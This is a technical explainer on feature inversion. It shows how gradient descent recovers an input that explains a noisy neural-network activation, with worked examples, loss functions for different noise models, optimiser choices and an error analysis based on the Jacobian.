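# Finding the input behind a noisy hidden activation by gradient descent, and reading what it shows about a network

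## The problem: a noisy activation and the input that would explain it

Feature inversion is the search for an input that would make a neural network produce a particular pattern of internal activity. With the network held fixed, the search starts from a guess at the input, computes how a small change to each part of the guess would affect the mismatch with the target pattern, adjusts the guess to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. Researchers have applied it to image classifiers, language models and models of the visual brain, mostly to learn what information about the input remains at a given depth in the network.

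The target pattern often contains noise, so it differs from what the network computes from its input, and there may be no input that reproduces it exactly. The search can still return the input whose noise-free pattern is closest to the target. That input is a picture or a sentence, which people can understand, unlike the list of numbers in the target pattern.

### Layers, activations and the forward map

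A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* (Ching, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer as a set of nodes, or units, connected to the layers just before and just after it. The input layer holds the measured variables, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's activation is the list of its units' activations.

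With the weights fixed and one layer chosen, the network up to that layer is a single function, the forward map f. It takes an input x and returns f(x), the chosen layer's activation without noise. The search also needs a gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the error with respect to each input number. The gradient points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the search steps the opposite way. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind most network training, computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards from the chosen layer. Feature inversion uses derivatives with respect to the input, instead of the weights as in training.

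The activation that needs explaining is the noisy response h:

h = f(x) + noise

### Where the noise comes from

Some networks have random units by design. In *Noise Optimization for Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), every neuron receives its own independent random term. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off randomly chosen units by multiplying their activations by zero instead of adding a random term to them.

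Networks built in physical hardware pick up noise even when none is added deliberately. *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025) uses separate symbols for the noisy and noise-free signals of a hidden layer, which correspond to h and f(x) here and are equal when the noise is off. Hardware noise varies in type and in where it enters the network. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) simulates additive and multiplicative noise, each either correlated or uncorrelated across units, and repeats every input image 100 times to measure the mean and variance of the output. In *General aspects of internal noise in spiking neural networks* (2026), the noise acts on a neuron's input current, membrane potential or output.

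Experimenters also add noise on purpose to test a network. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) add σ times a random Gaussian vector to the activations without changing the input or the weights. Setting σ = 0 gives the ordinary network. They run the network many times and count how often its prediction changes. In an image classifier, a typical picture of a horse kept its label in most runs at σ = 0.2, while the predictions for an unusual one shifted early towards "bird" or "airplane".

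In brain recordings, the noise comes from both the tissue and the instruments. A neuron in an animal's visual cortex will usually fire a different number of spikes when the animal sees the same picture twice, and the recording adds its own errors. *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* uses image features decoded from brain activity. The distribution of the noise in those features was not known beforehand, so the paper estimates it from each subject's trials without illusions, with a separate distribution for each unit.

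The equation h = f(x) + noise covers all of these cases only if "noise" means the whole difference h − f(x), whatever its cause. That difference can depend on the input, as multiplicative noise does, and its average can be nonzero. For example, a unit that outputs zero for negative sums and passes positive sums unchanged will output 0 if its sum is exactly zero and there is no noise. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added before the cut-off, the average output is about 0.4σ, because the unit removes negative noise and keeps positive noise. Averaging many repeats would therefore not recover f(x). In a brain, nobody can switch off the noise, so f has to be a model fitted to recordings, and h − f(x) includes that model's errors.

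### Four quantities to keep apart

A very small network can show what the search does with noise. It has one input, x, and a layer of two units whose noise-free activations are cos x and sin x. Plotted against each other, these activations form a circle of radius 1, which is the reachable set. If the true input is 0, the noise-free activation f(x) is (1, 0). Adding noise of (0.2, 0.3) gives a noisy activation of (1.2, 0.3), which lies outside the circle, so no input can produce it. The best the search can do is find the nearest point on the circle.

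| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| True input | x | 0 |
| Noisy response | h | (1.20, 0.30) |
| Estimated input, or deterministic counterpart | x̂ | 0.245 |
| Clean activation of the estimate | f(x̂) | (0.97, 0.24) |

The estimate x̂ is the deterministic counterpart of h, meaning the input whose noise-free activation f(x̂) is the closest to h that the search found. The residual is the remaining difference, h − f(x̂), which here is (0.23, 0.06). The noise had a length of 0.36 and the residual has a length of 0.24, so the search has attributed part of the noise to a change in the input from 0 to 0.245.

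Of the four quantities, x and x̂ are inputs, and h and f(x̂) are activations. Agreement between one pair does not guarantee agreement between the other. A small residual means that h and f(x̂) are close, but x̂ may not resemble x, which the experimenter does not know in many applications.

### Why the estimate need not equal the true input

In the circle example, the noise alone causes the shift from x to x̂. Its component along the circle is identical to the effect of a change of input, so no method that uses only h could tell the two apart. The shift is still useful because it describes the noise as a change to the input. If the counterpart of a noisy activation shows the original face turned slightly to the left, then the noise changed that layer's activation in roughly the way that turning the face would have.

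Only some noise can be translated into a change in the input. Ren and colleagues point out that a small input change ε moves the activation by about Jε, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the input. Changes of this form are typically a narrow subset of the changes that noise can cause, though how narrow depends on the layer. If the layer has fewer units than the input has numbers, Jε may in principle point in any direction in activation space, and the search can then reproduce small noise completely, leaving no residual.

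Many networks also map different inputs to the same activation, so x̂ can differ from x even without noise. Goswami and Grover (2022) encounter this problem in *PATHFINDER* when designing electrical stimuli for neurons, because many stimuli produce the same firing rate. They illustrate it with the cosine. The cosine of 3π/2 is 0, but the usual inverse cosine of 0 is π/2, whose cosine is also 0, so the inverse reproduces the response exactly but returns a different input. All the inputs that produce a given activation form its pre-image, and the search returns one of them.

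Which member the search finds depends on where it starts and on any prior, meaning a preference among inputs that the experimenter adds to the error or builds into the search. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, ran such a search on an image from three random starts. All three results matched the target activation about equally well but resembled the source image only weakly. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, matched prescribed class scores instead of hidden activations and found images that look like random speckle, yet score at least 0.9 for the intended handwritten digit and at most 0.1 for every other. Such differences between x̂ and x show what the network ignores, because they did not affect the numbers that the search had to match.

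Shu regards the ambiguity as a defect because matching the target does not identify the input that produced it. Shu's proposed method uses the true input to fix the network's local derivatives, then traces the activation back. This is useful for finding what a feature extracts from a known input x, but it can't be used when only h is available, and the result is not meant to be an input that reproduces the activation.

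x̂ may also differ from x because the search stopped at a local minimum, an input from which every small change raises the error although a better input exists elsewhere. The distance between x̂ and x then reflects the search more than the network. An experimenter who knows x can check for this by running the same search, from the same start, on the noise-free f(x). Any difference that also appears there does not come from the noise.

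### Related tasks

Activation maximisation looks for an input that drives a unit, or a weighted combination of units, as high as possible. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) treats it and inversion within one framework, where they differ only in what the search minimises. Inversion minimises the squared distance between f(x) and the target, divided by the squared length of the target, while maximisation minimises the negative inner product of f(x) with a vector of weights. Because the distance cannot fall below zero, inversion has a definite point of success, and reaching it requires matching the silent units as well as the active ones. Maximisation has no target value. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* applies maximisation to model neurons that emulate voxels, the small volumes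 of tissue that a brain scan resolves. The resulting image shows what a voxel responds to most strongly in general, whereas inversion is used to find an input that explains one response on one occasion.

The term "gradient inversion" can be confusing here because it often refers to recovering training data from weight gradients. That method starts with the derivative of the training error with respect to the weights, computed on someone's private example. It then searches for an example that would yield the same derivative, rather than one that would match a hidden activation.

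A third option is to train a second network to turn activations into inputs. Such a decoder is much faster once trained, but Mahendran and Vedaldi warn that it may return an "average pre-image". Suppose f(x) = x², so that −1 and 1 both give an activation of 1. A decoder trained on equal numbers of both to minimise squared error will output 0, which gives an activation of 0 instead of 1. Gradient descent on the input would settle on −1 or 1, both correct. The decoder's output also reflects patterns in its training data, so a plausible detail may come from those patterns rather than from the activation.

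### From spelling to steered language models

Williams (1986) gave the earliest known statement of the method in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*. He observed that a network relates an input pattern, a set of weights and an output pattern, and that any one can be solved for given the other two. Learning solves for the weights, but the same squared error and backward pass can be used to solve for the input if the weights are held fixed.

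Williams demonstrated the method by running a miniature text-to-speech network in reverse. He trained it on seven words, among them "can", "war" and "won", to give the right phoneme for a letter in its context. He then fixed the weights, set the unknown letter units to a neutral value of about 0.1, and adjusted them, typically for 50 steps, until the network produced a chosen phoneme. He took the letter with the largest value in each position as the answer. When he presented the phonemes of a word one after another, the vowel was ambiguous at first, but in every case the correct one became the clear favourite once he presented the next phoneme. Williams noted that the problem is generally underdetermined, so one has to look for a solution that is near a given starting point or that satisfies several demands at once. He used only output patterns as targets, and later work extended the method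 to hidden layers and noise.

Others reached the idea independently. In a 1992 message to a Usenet discussion group, *Re: Network Inversion*, Linden named Williams's paper as the first he had found. He also listed his own work with Kindermann, including *Inversion of Multilayer Nets* (1989) and experiments on handwritten digits. By then people were using inversion to plan the movements of controllers and to generate informative training examples, and Linden mentioned local minima and many-to-one mappings as difficulties. A version of the method in Kindermann and Linden's *Inversion of neural networks by gradient descent* (1992) became a built-in function of SNNS, a neural network simulator.

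Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) revived the method in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applying it with image priors to deep vision networks. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later recovered exact text prompts from hidden activations.

In 2026 the targets came to include deliberately altered activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied steering, which adds a fixed vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. They used Nikolaou and colleagues' procedure, which tries candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) one position at a time. It recovered the original prompts from unaltered activations in three small models, but on steered activations it found no match at the first token for any model or prompt. When Mishra and colleagues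 accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt. In terms of the circle example, x̂ equalled x and the steering ended up in the residual, the reverse of what happens when a search finds an unrecognisable image that matches an activation perfectly. An exact match was unlikely because prompts are discrete and their activations are isolated points, which almost any continuous disturbance will miss. The distance to the nearest point is more informative, and here it was large.

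An altered activation can also differ from a natural one in ways that simple statistics do not capture. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew random artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and passed both kinds through further layers of three language models. At the best layer of each model, the amount an activation grew in length distinguished the natural activation from the artificial one in 96 to nearly 100 per cent of pairs. After more layers the artificial activations began to grow like natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. If they are right, part of the difference between h and f(x̂) at one layer may disappear a few layers later, and the choice of layer affects how much the residual matters to the network's output.

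## Setting up the squared error and running the descent

Gradient descent needs a single number to reduce. In feature inversion that number is usually half the squared distance between the candidate input's activation and the noisy response:

L(x) = ½‖f(x) − h‖² = ½ Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − hᵢ)²

The sum runs over the units i of the chosen layer. The factor ½ cancels the 2 that appears when we differentiate, and it does not affect which input fits best.

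### What the squared error assumes about the noise

Squared error follows from a particular model of the noise. Suppose that each unit's noise is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same variance σ². If the input was x, the probability density of the response h is

p(h | x) = Πᵢ (2πσ²)^(−½) exp(−(hᵢ − fᵢ(x))² / 2σ²)

and its negative logarithm is L(x)/σ² plus a constant. The input with the smallest squared error is therefore the one under which h was most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate. The variance only rescales L, so an experimenter can run the search without knowing how strong the noise is. Maximum likelihood takes no account of how plausible an input is in itself, which is the job of a prior.

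If the noise varies in strength between units, or is correlated across them, the loss needs the noise covariance matrix Σ, which holds each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere:

L(x) = ½ (f(x) − h)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − h)

With independent noise, this divides each unit's squared error by that unit's variance, so noisier units count for less. With correlated noise, it also accounts for how the noise in different units varies together. If the noise in two units usually rises and falls together, a rise in one and a fall in the other is stronger evidence for a different input than a rise in both.

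*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Gaussian likelihood for errors in a compressed image code, and its way of computing that likelihood carries over to activations. The method factors Σ as AAᵀ, where A is a lower triangular matrix, so the weighted error for an error vector r becomes ½‖A⁻¹r‖². This is ordinary squared error, applied after A⁻¹ has made the errors uncorrelated and equal in variance. For 100,000 units, a matrix A with no entries left out would have about five billion of them. The paper keeps only the entries that link nearby image positions, so their number grows in proportion to the number of values.

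Their likelihood also contains the term ½ log det Σ. This term is constant when Σ is fixed, but multiplicative noise makes Σ depend on the input. Without the term, the search could then lower its loss by moving to an input for which the model predicts very strong noise, where almost any error adds little to the loss.

Other noise distributions call for other measures of error. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) considers noise added after a layer's nonlinearity and works with bounds on the largest single error or on the sum of absolute errors. The sum of absolute errors suits noise with occasional large outliers, which would dominate the search under squared error.

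Spike counts are a common special case. A count cannot be negative, and neurons that fire more also tend to vary more. The standard model is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If fᵢ(x) is the predicted average count of neuron i, the negative log-probability of observing hᵢ spikes is, up to a constant,

fᵢ(x) − hᵢ log fᵢ(x)

*Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (2026) gives the derivative of the Poisson loss with respect to the predicted count as 1 − hᵢ/fᵢ. This equals (fᵢ − hᵢ)/fᵢ, the squared-error derivative divided by the predicted variance. Observing 4 spikes where the model predicts 2 therefore produces a derivative 25 times as large as observing 52 where it predicts 50. The same derivation shows that a model trained on single trials with this loss learns the average response to each stimulus, so its prediction can serve as the noise-free f.

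*Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* (Bauer, Margrie and Clopath, 2026) used the Poisson loss to reconstruct films that mice had watched. It added 10⁻⁸ inside the logarithm to keep the loss finite when the model predicts no activity. The data were activity estimated from calcium fluorescence, not spike counts, so the Poisson model was only an approximation. *It takes neurons to understand neurons* (Cobos, Muhammad and colleagues, 2022) used mean squared error for the same kind of recording, after normalising the responses by their mean and standard deviation.

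### The gradient

The derivative of L with respect to one input number xⱼ is Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − hᵢ) ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. For all the input numbers together, this is

∇L(x) = Jᵀ(f(x) − h)

where the Jacobian J has one row per unit and one column per input number. Each unit's error goes back to the input numbers that affect the unit, in proportion to how strongly they affect it. With a noise covariance the gradient becomes JᵀΣ⁻¹(f(x) − h).

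Writing out J would be impractical. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the first convolutional layer of VGG19, a widely studied image classifier, has about 3.2 million units. Their Jacobian would have some 480 billion entries. Backpropagation obtains the product Jᵀ(f(x) − h) without it. If the network up to the chosen layer consists of K stages, J is the product J_K … J₂J₁ of the stages' own Jacobians, and

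Jᵀr = J₁ᵀ(J₂ᵀ( … (J_Kᵀ r)))

where r = f(x) − h. Working from the innermost bracket outwards, the computer only ever carries a single vector from one stage to the one before it. This costs roughly as much as a few forward passes.

Training also combines the vector with each stage's inputs to get derivatives for the weights, a step that inversion leaves out.

*Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) made an early attempt at descent without backpropagation. It applied the same squared error to HOG, a hand-designed image descriptor based on local edge directions, and estimated the derivatives numerically. The results were poor, which the paper attributes to HOG's sensitivity to noise and to frequent local minima. Mahendran and Vedaldi later rebuilt HOG from neural network layers so that backpropagation could supply exact derivatives. Their search left an average error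 of 37 per cent of the target's squared length, compared with 60 per cent for a trained HOG inverter. They also used image priors, so exact derivatives may not fully explain this result, but descent evidently can work despite the local minima.

### The loop

```
x ← starting input
repeat up to T times:
    a ← f(x)                   # forward pass: noise off, weights frozen
    r ← a − h                  # error at each unit
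    if ½‖r‖² is the lowest so far:
        x̂ ← x                  # remember the best input
    if the loss has levelled off: stop
    g ← Jᵀr                    # backward pass to the input
    x ← x − η·g                # η is the step size
    x ← nearest permitted input   # e.g. pixel values between 0 and 255
return x̂, f(x̂) and the residual h − f(x̂)
```

"Noise off" means disabling dropout and any other random element during the search. If additive noise stayed on at the chosen layer, the gradient would still be correct on average but would vary randomly from step to step. Noise before a nonlinearity would do more harm, because it shifts the average activation and so changes the objective.

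The forward map must also include any preprocessing that the network normally applies to its inputs. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, where they generated model metamers, which are inputs made to match another input's activations at one layer. They treated the subtraction of average colour values as part of the model, and the gradient passed through it.

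Noise also affects when to stop the descent. *The Algorithm* (University of Stuttgart, 1995) describes the SNNS simulator's inversion procedure, which halts when the distance to the target falls below a preset limit. That works when some input can produce the target exactly, but a noisy response usually leaves a residual, and the descent will never reach a limit set below it. It is safer to stop when the loss no longer falls, or after a fixed number of steps.

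### An example with three units

Let the input x have two numbers and the layer have three units, with f(x) = ReLU(Wx). ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so before ReLU the units compute the first input number, the second, and their sum. The true input (1, 2) gives f(x) = (1, 2, 3). Adding noise of (0.3, −0.3, 0.3) gives h = (1.3, 1.7, 3.3). No input produces this h exactly, because 1.3 and 1.7 add up to 3.0, not 3.3.

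The search starts at (1, 1), where the activation is (1, 1, 2) and the error f(x) − h is (−0.3, −0.7, −1.3). The loss is ½(0.09 + 0.49 + 1.69) = 1.135. All three weighted sums are positive, so the rectifier changes nothing and J = W. The first input number feeds units one and three, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is −0.3 − 1.3 = −1.6. The second feeds units two and three, so its derivative is −0.7 − 1.3 = −2.0. With a step size of 0.3, the new input is (1 + 0.48, 1 + 0.60) = (1.48, 1.60).

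| Step | Input x | Error f(x) − h | Gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (−0.3, −0.7, −1.3) | (−1.6, −2.0) | 1.135 |
| 1 | (1.48, 1.60) | (0.18, −0.10, −0.22) | (−0.04, −0.32) | 0.0454 |
| 2 | (1.492, 1.696) | (0.192, −0.004, −0.112) | (0.080, −0.116) | 0.0247 |
| 3 | (1.468, 1.731) | (0.168, 0.031, −0.101) | (0.067, −0.070) | 0.0197 |
| Limit | (1.4, 1.8) | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0, 0) | 0.015 |

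The search converges to x̂ = (1.4, 1.8), with clean activation (1.4, 1.8, 3.2). The errors there are nonzero but cancel when the backward pass adds them, so no small change to the input lowers the loss. The true input has a loss of 0.135, nine times the minimum, because x̂ fits part of the noise.

The first step removes most of the loss and later steps remove little, because the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others. Raising both inputs together changes all three units, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the third unit unchanged. With a step size of 0.3, each step leaves a tenth of the remaining distance to the solution in the first direction and seven tenths in the second. It takes 15 steps to bring both inputs within 0.001 of their final values. A larger step speeds up the slow direction, but above 2/3 the search overshoots by more each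 time in the steep direction. Image networks have the same problem with far greater differences in steepness, so most searches use a more elaborate method than a fixed step.

If the third unit's noise had twice the standard deviation of the others', its squared error would be weighted a quarter as much, and the solution in this example would move to (1.35, 1.75), closer to the input that fits the first two units' activations.

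### Which activations to match

The natural layer to match is the one where the noise enters. If the noise enters before the matched layer, the layers in between mix it, so it becomes correlated across units and dependent on the input, and plain squared error no longer corresponds to the likelihood under that noise. The purpose of the study may still be a reason to match another layer, since a late layer shows what the network retains for its task, while an early one usually determines the input more closely. Computing time matters less, since Mahendran and Vedaldi needed a few seconds on an ordinary processor for shallow layers and a few minutes for deep ones.

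The loss can also cover only part of a layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi multiply the errors by a mask of ones and zeros, which removes chosen units from the loss. Masking a unit known to be faulty is equivalent to assuming its noise has infinite variance.

In a layer with rectifiers, the experimenter must choose between the values before and after rectification, and noise makes this choice matter more. If the true input to the three-unit network is (1, −3), the weighted sums are (1, −3, −2) and the rectified activations are (1, 0, 0). Adding the earlier noise after the rectifier gives h = (1.3, −0.3, 0.3). No input can make the second unit's rectified activation negative, so a loss of at least ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 will remain. The best input is (1.3, −1.0). Its second number is far from −3 because the noise makes the inactive third unit look slightly active, and the search has to find an input that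 activates it.

If the same noise enters before the rectifier and the experimenter can read the values there, the target is (1.3, −3.3, −1.7) and the search returns (1.4, −3.2). Values before the rectifier therefore preserve more information about the input, and they stay in range even if noise makes them negative. But matching them forces the estimate to reproduce negative sums that the next layer never receives, so rectified values are the better target for studying what the layer passes on.

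Rectified layers also make the descent harder. A silent unit has a derivative of zero, so no error passes back through it. In the first example, all three units are silent at a starting input of (−1, −1), so the gradient is zero and the search stays there, with a loss of 7.735. Feather and colleagues met this problem because their random starting inputs left many units at zero. They treated the derivative of the rectifier at the matched layer as 1 everywhere and left the rectifiers in earlier layers unchanged. In the example, this gives a gradient of (−4.6, −5.0), and one step at a learning rate of 0.3 reaches (0.38, 0.50), where all three units are active.

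The remedy was safe for Feather and colleagues because their targets came from natural images and sounds and were never negative after rectification. With noisy targets, it can lead the search to a poor solution. In the example with true input (1, −3), the second unit's target is −0.3, but its rectified output cannot go below zero, so the altered derivative keeps pushing the unit's sum down. This pushes the third unit down as well, and the search settles at an activation of (1.6, 0, 0), with three times the minimum loss. Setting the negative entry of h to zero beforehand fixes the problem here, and the search returns (1.3, −1.0).

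### Preparing the target

If the same input has produced several noisy responses, the experimenter can average them first. Nothing is lost compared with fitting all of them at once, because for n responses with average h̄

Σₖ ½‖f(x) − hₖ‖² = (n/2)‖f(x) − h̄‖² + constant

and the same input minimises both sides. The Poisson loss has this property too. Averaging n independent responses divides the noise variance by n. Cobos and colleagues showed their test images 40 times each, which would cut the noise's standard deviation by a factor of about 6.3 if the trials were independent. They usually inverted the averages. Their reconstructions from single presentations were noisier but still resembled the originals.

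Averaging responses is useful to an experimenter who wants to recover the picture that was on the screen. But it removes the difference between the response on one occasion and the usual response, so it doesn't work for an experimenter who wants to describe that difference.

Dividing the squared error by the squared length of the target, as Mahendran and Vedaldi do, makes errors comparable between layers whose activations differ in size. It also keeps the balance between the error and any prior roughly constant. For a fixed h, the minimum of the error stays in the same place. In the first three-unit example ‖h‖² is 15.47, so the squared error of 0.03 at the solution becomes 0.0019, or 0.19 per cent. The division also shrinks the gradient, so if the normalised error is written without the factor ½, the step size would have to rise from 0.3 to 2.32 to give the same path. Noise usually lengthens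 h, so the same percentage can mean a larger absolute error in a noisier response.

An experimenter who adds the noise deliberately must also decide how much to add. A given σ may be negligible in one layer and overwhelming in another. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, chose σ to produce a set correlation distance c between the clean and noisy activations, where correlation distance is one minus the correlation coefficient. For layers with many units they used

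σ² ≈ Var(f(x)) · (1/(1 − c)² − 1)

where Var(f(x)) is the variance of the clean activation's values across the units. A distance of 0.1 requires noise with about a quarter of the activation's own variance, and a distance of 0.5 requires three times that variance.

### Starting point, optimiser and budget

The starting point matters, as Linden and Kindermann (1989) observed. Different starts can lead to different local minima, and the gradient changes the input only in directions that affect the layer, so anything in the input that doesn't affect the layer can stay as it was at the start. Mahendran and Vedaldi begin with random noise so that the algorithm's only information about the original image comes from the target. Repeating the descent from different random starts also shows which features of the result vary. A uniform grey image is just as uninformative, but it gives the same result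 each time and leaves no random speckle.

Descent is faster when it starts from a real picture whose activation is already close to the target. *MAME*, a study of how people perceive such generated images, starts this way and runs 50 steps. A short search is reasonable there because the targets differ from the reference image's features in only one component. When the input is unknown, details of the starting picture may survive in x̂ and look like evidence about the noisy response. A test of recovery should never start from the true input.

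Most searches use an optimiser that adapts the step size for each input number. Adam, a common choice, keeps running averages of each derivative and of its square, and takes smaller steps where derivatives have been large. The optimiser's settings can affect the answer as well as the speed. Onoo and colleagues used AdamW, which in its standard PyTorch version also shrinks every number slightly towards zero at each step. With the learning rate and number of steps in their direct search over pixels, a pixel that never received a gradient would lose about 40 per cent of its starting value. This shrinkage acts as a weak prior for small values, although the loss function contains no such prior.

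Methods that use curvature need fewer steps. Pattichis and colleagues used the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which finds the change of input Δ from

(JᵀJ + μI)Δ = −Jᵀ(f(x) − h)

where I is the identity matrix and the number μ limits the size of the step. In the first three-unit example with μ = 0, a single step from (1, 1) lands exactly on (1.4, 1.8). The catch is that the method needs the Jacobian itself. That was feasible for Pattichis and colleagues, who matched ten class scores, but is usually too expensive for a large hidden layer. L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, avoids this cost, but Mahendran and Vedaldi saw no significant benefit from it in preliminary inversion experiments. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) replaces descent through the whole network with a different scheme. It treats the activations of the intermediate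 layers as additional unknowns and solves for one layer at a time, because each of these smaller problems is convex and so has no inferior local minima.

| Search | Start | Update | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | Random noise | Adaptive steps with momentum | 300 |
| Feather and colleagues | Random noise | Step length at most 1, halved every 3,000 steps | 24,000 |
| Onoo and colleagues, direct pixel search | Random pixels | AdamW, rate 0.01 falling to zero | 10,000 |
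| Cobos and colleagues | Blank image | Gradient blurred at each step | 1,000 |
| Bauer and colleagues | Uniform grey film | Adam without the squared average, rate 1,000 | 1,000 |
| *MAME* | Reference image | Adam | 50 |
| Pattichis and colleagues | Random image | Levenberg–Marquardt | Up to 30 |

The step sizes in the table are not comparable. Bauer and colleagues could use a rate of 1,000 because they first divided the gradient by its overall size, and their pixels ran from 0 to 255. Mahendran and Vedaldi set the initial rate to a hundredth of the step that would bring a typical pixel to zero if their penalty on extreme pixel values were the only term. With their settings, this rate is about 10.7. Feather and colleagues instead limit how far the whole image can move in one step, so a single steep gradient can't throw the search off course. Their repeated halving of the step size then lets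 the search settle.

Running times depend more on the model than on the number of steps. Cobos and colleagues ran the 1,000 steps in about 5 seconds for a small still image. Bauer and colleagues needed about an hour for a ten-second film with one model. When there are many responses to invert, a trained decoder may be the only practical option.

Cobos and colleagues chose their step size and amount of blurring by comparing reconstructions with the original pictures, which is only possible when the true inputs are known. When the input is unknown, an experimenter can first tune the search on known inputs, adding noise of similar strength to their activations, and then keep the settings fixed. Tuning on clean activations alone would favour settings that reproduce every detail of the target, and on a noisy response those settings would reproduce the noise too.

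## How noise in the activation shifts the recovered input

When the noise is small, the Jacobian J at the true input determines how far the recovered input moves. Suppose the search works perfectly and returns the input with the smallest squared error. A small change δ in the input moves the activation from f(x) to about f(x) + Jδ. The noisy response is h = f(x) + n, where n is the noise, so the search minimises

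L ≈ ½‖Jδ − n‖²

This is linear least squares, with the solution

x̂ − x ≈ J⁺n

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. If J has full column rank, meaning that every small change of input changes the activation, then J⁺ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ. Suppose also that the noise has mean zero and is independent across units with variance σ². The shift is then zero on average, and its covariance is J⁺(σ²I)(J⁺)ᵀ, which simplifies to

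Cov(x̂ − x) ≈ σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹

The three-unit network with true input (1, 2) and noise (0.3, −0.3, 0.3) provides a check. While all three units are active, JᵀJ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and Jᵀn is (0.6, 0). The formula then gives a shift of (0.4, −0.2) and a recovered input of (1.4, 1.8), which matches the descent's result. The covariance formula gives each input number an error variance of ⅔σ², compared with σ² if the layer had only its first two units, and gives the two errors a correlation of −0.5. The correlation is negative because the third unit measures the sum of the inputs, which limits errors in the same direction more than errors in opposite directions.

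The match is exact because a network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into polytopes and applies one linear function within each, as Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) describe in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*. The formula holds as long as the shifted input stays in the same polytope.

The formula is only approximate where f curves. In the circle example, J at the true input is (0, 1), so the formula gives a shift of 0.3 for the noise (0.2, 0.3). The actual shift was 0.245, because the outward part of the noise puts the target on a larger circle, where the same sideways distance covers a smaller angle. If the 0.2 had pointed inward instead, the shift would have been 0.359. Much stronger noise can also make an entirely different input fit best, which no linear formula can predict.

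### Weak directions dominate the error

The singular value decomposition of J shows which input directions have large errors. It pairs each of a set of perpendicular directions in input space with a direction in activation space. A unit change of input along one of these directions moves the activation by a distance s, the singular value. Inversion divides by s, so noise of standard deviation σ along the paired activation direction becomes an input error of standard deviation σ/s. If σ = 0.1, the error is 0.02 when s = 5 and 10 when s = 0.01. For pixels limited to values between 0 and 1, an error of 10 is meaningless, and the limits would stop the search long before it got that far.

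The matrix JᵀJ is also used to study perception. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) considers networks with white Gaussian noise in their responses. For these networks, JᵀJ is proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how well the noisy response distinguishes an image from slightly altered versions. Its eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues predict the distortions that an observer would notice most and least. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (Martinez-Garcia, Cyriac and colleagues, 2017) derives the Jacobian for layered models of human vision, where it determines how a region of uncertainty in the responses maps back onto images.

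In feature inversion, x̂ therefore usually differs from x mostly in ways that barely change the layer's activation, so a large visible change in the recovered picture may correspond to very little noise. If x is known, the size of J(x̂ − x) is a better measure of the noise than the visible change, because J(x̂ − x) is the change in activation that the shift produces.

Weak directions can become weaker with depth. Behrmann and colleagues computed all the singular values of a small image classifier for 50 test images. From the first layer to the fifth, the largest singular value grew while the small ones fell considerably. Noise of the same strength would therefore cause smaller errors in the strong directions of a deeper layer and larger errors in the weak ones. The sixth layer had far fewer nonzero singular values, because it reduced the resolution and its rectifiers set some units to zero.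 Its inverse was more stable, but the layer had lost many input directions. Noise does not shift the estimate along an input direction whose singular value is zero.

Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, study the error from the opposite point of view. They consider people who send a network's activations to an untrusted server instead of their data, and who want the inversion to fail. For Gaussian noise added to the activations, they prove that the average squared error per input number is at least

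(1/d) · Tr[(E[JᵀJ]/σ² + S)⁻¹]

for any method of reconstruction, including a trained decoder. Here d is the number of input numbers, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and E is an average over inputs. The matrix S describes how much is known about the inputs beforehand, and for Gaussian inputs it is the inverse of their covariance. With S = 0 and a linear map of full column rank, the bound equals the average variance from the covariance formula above.

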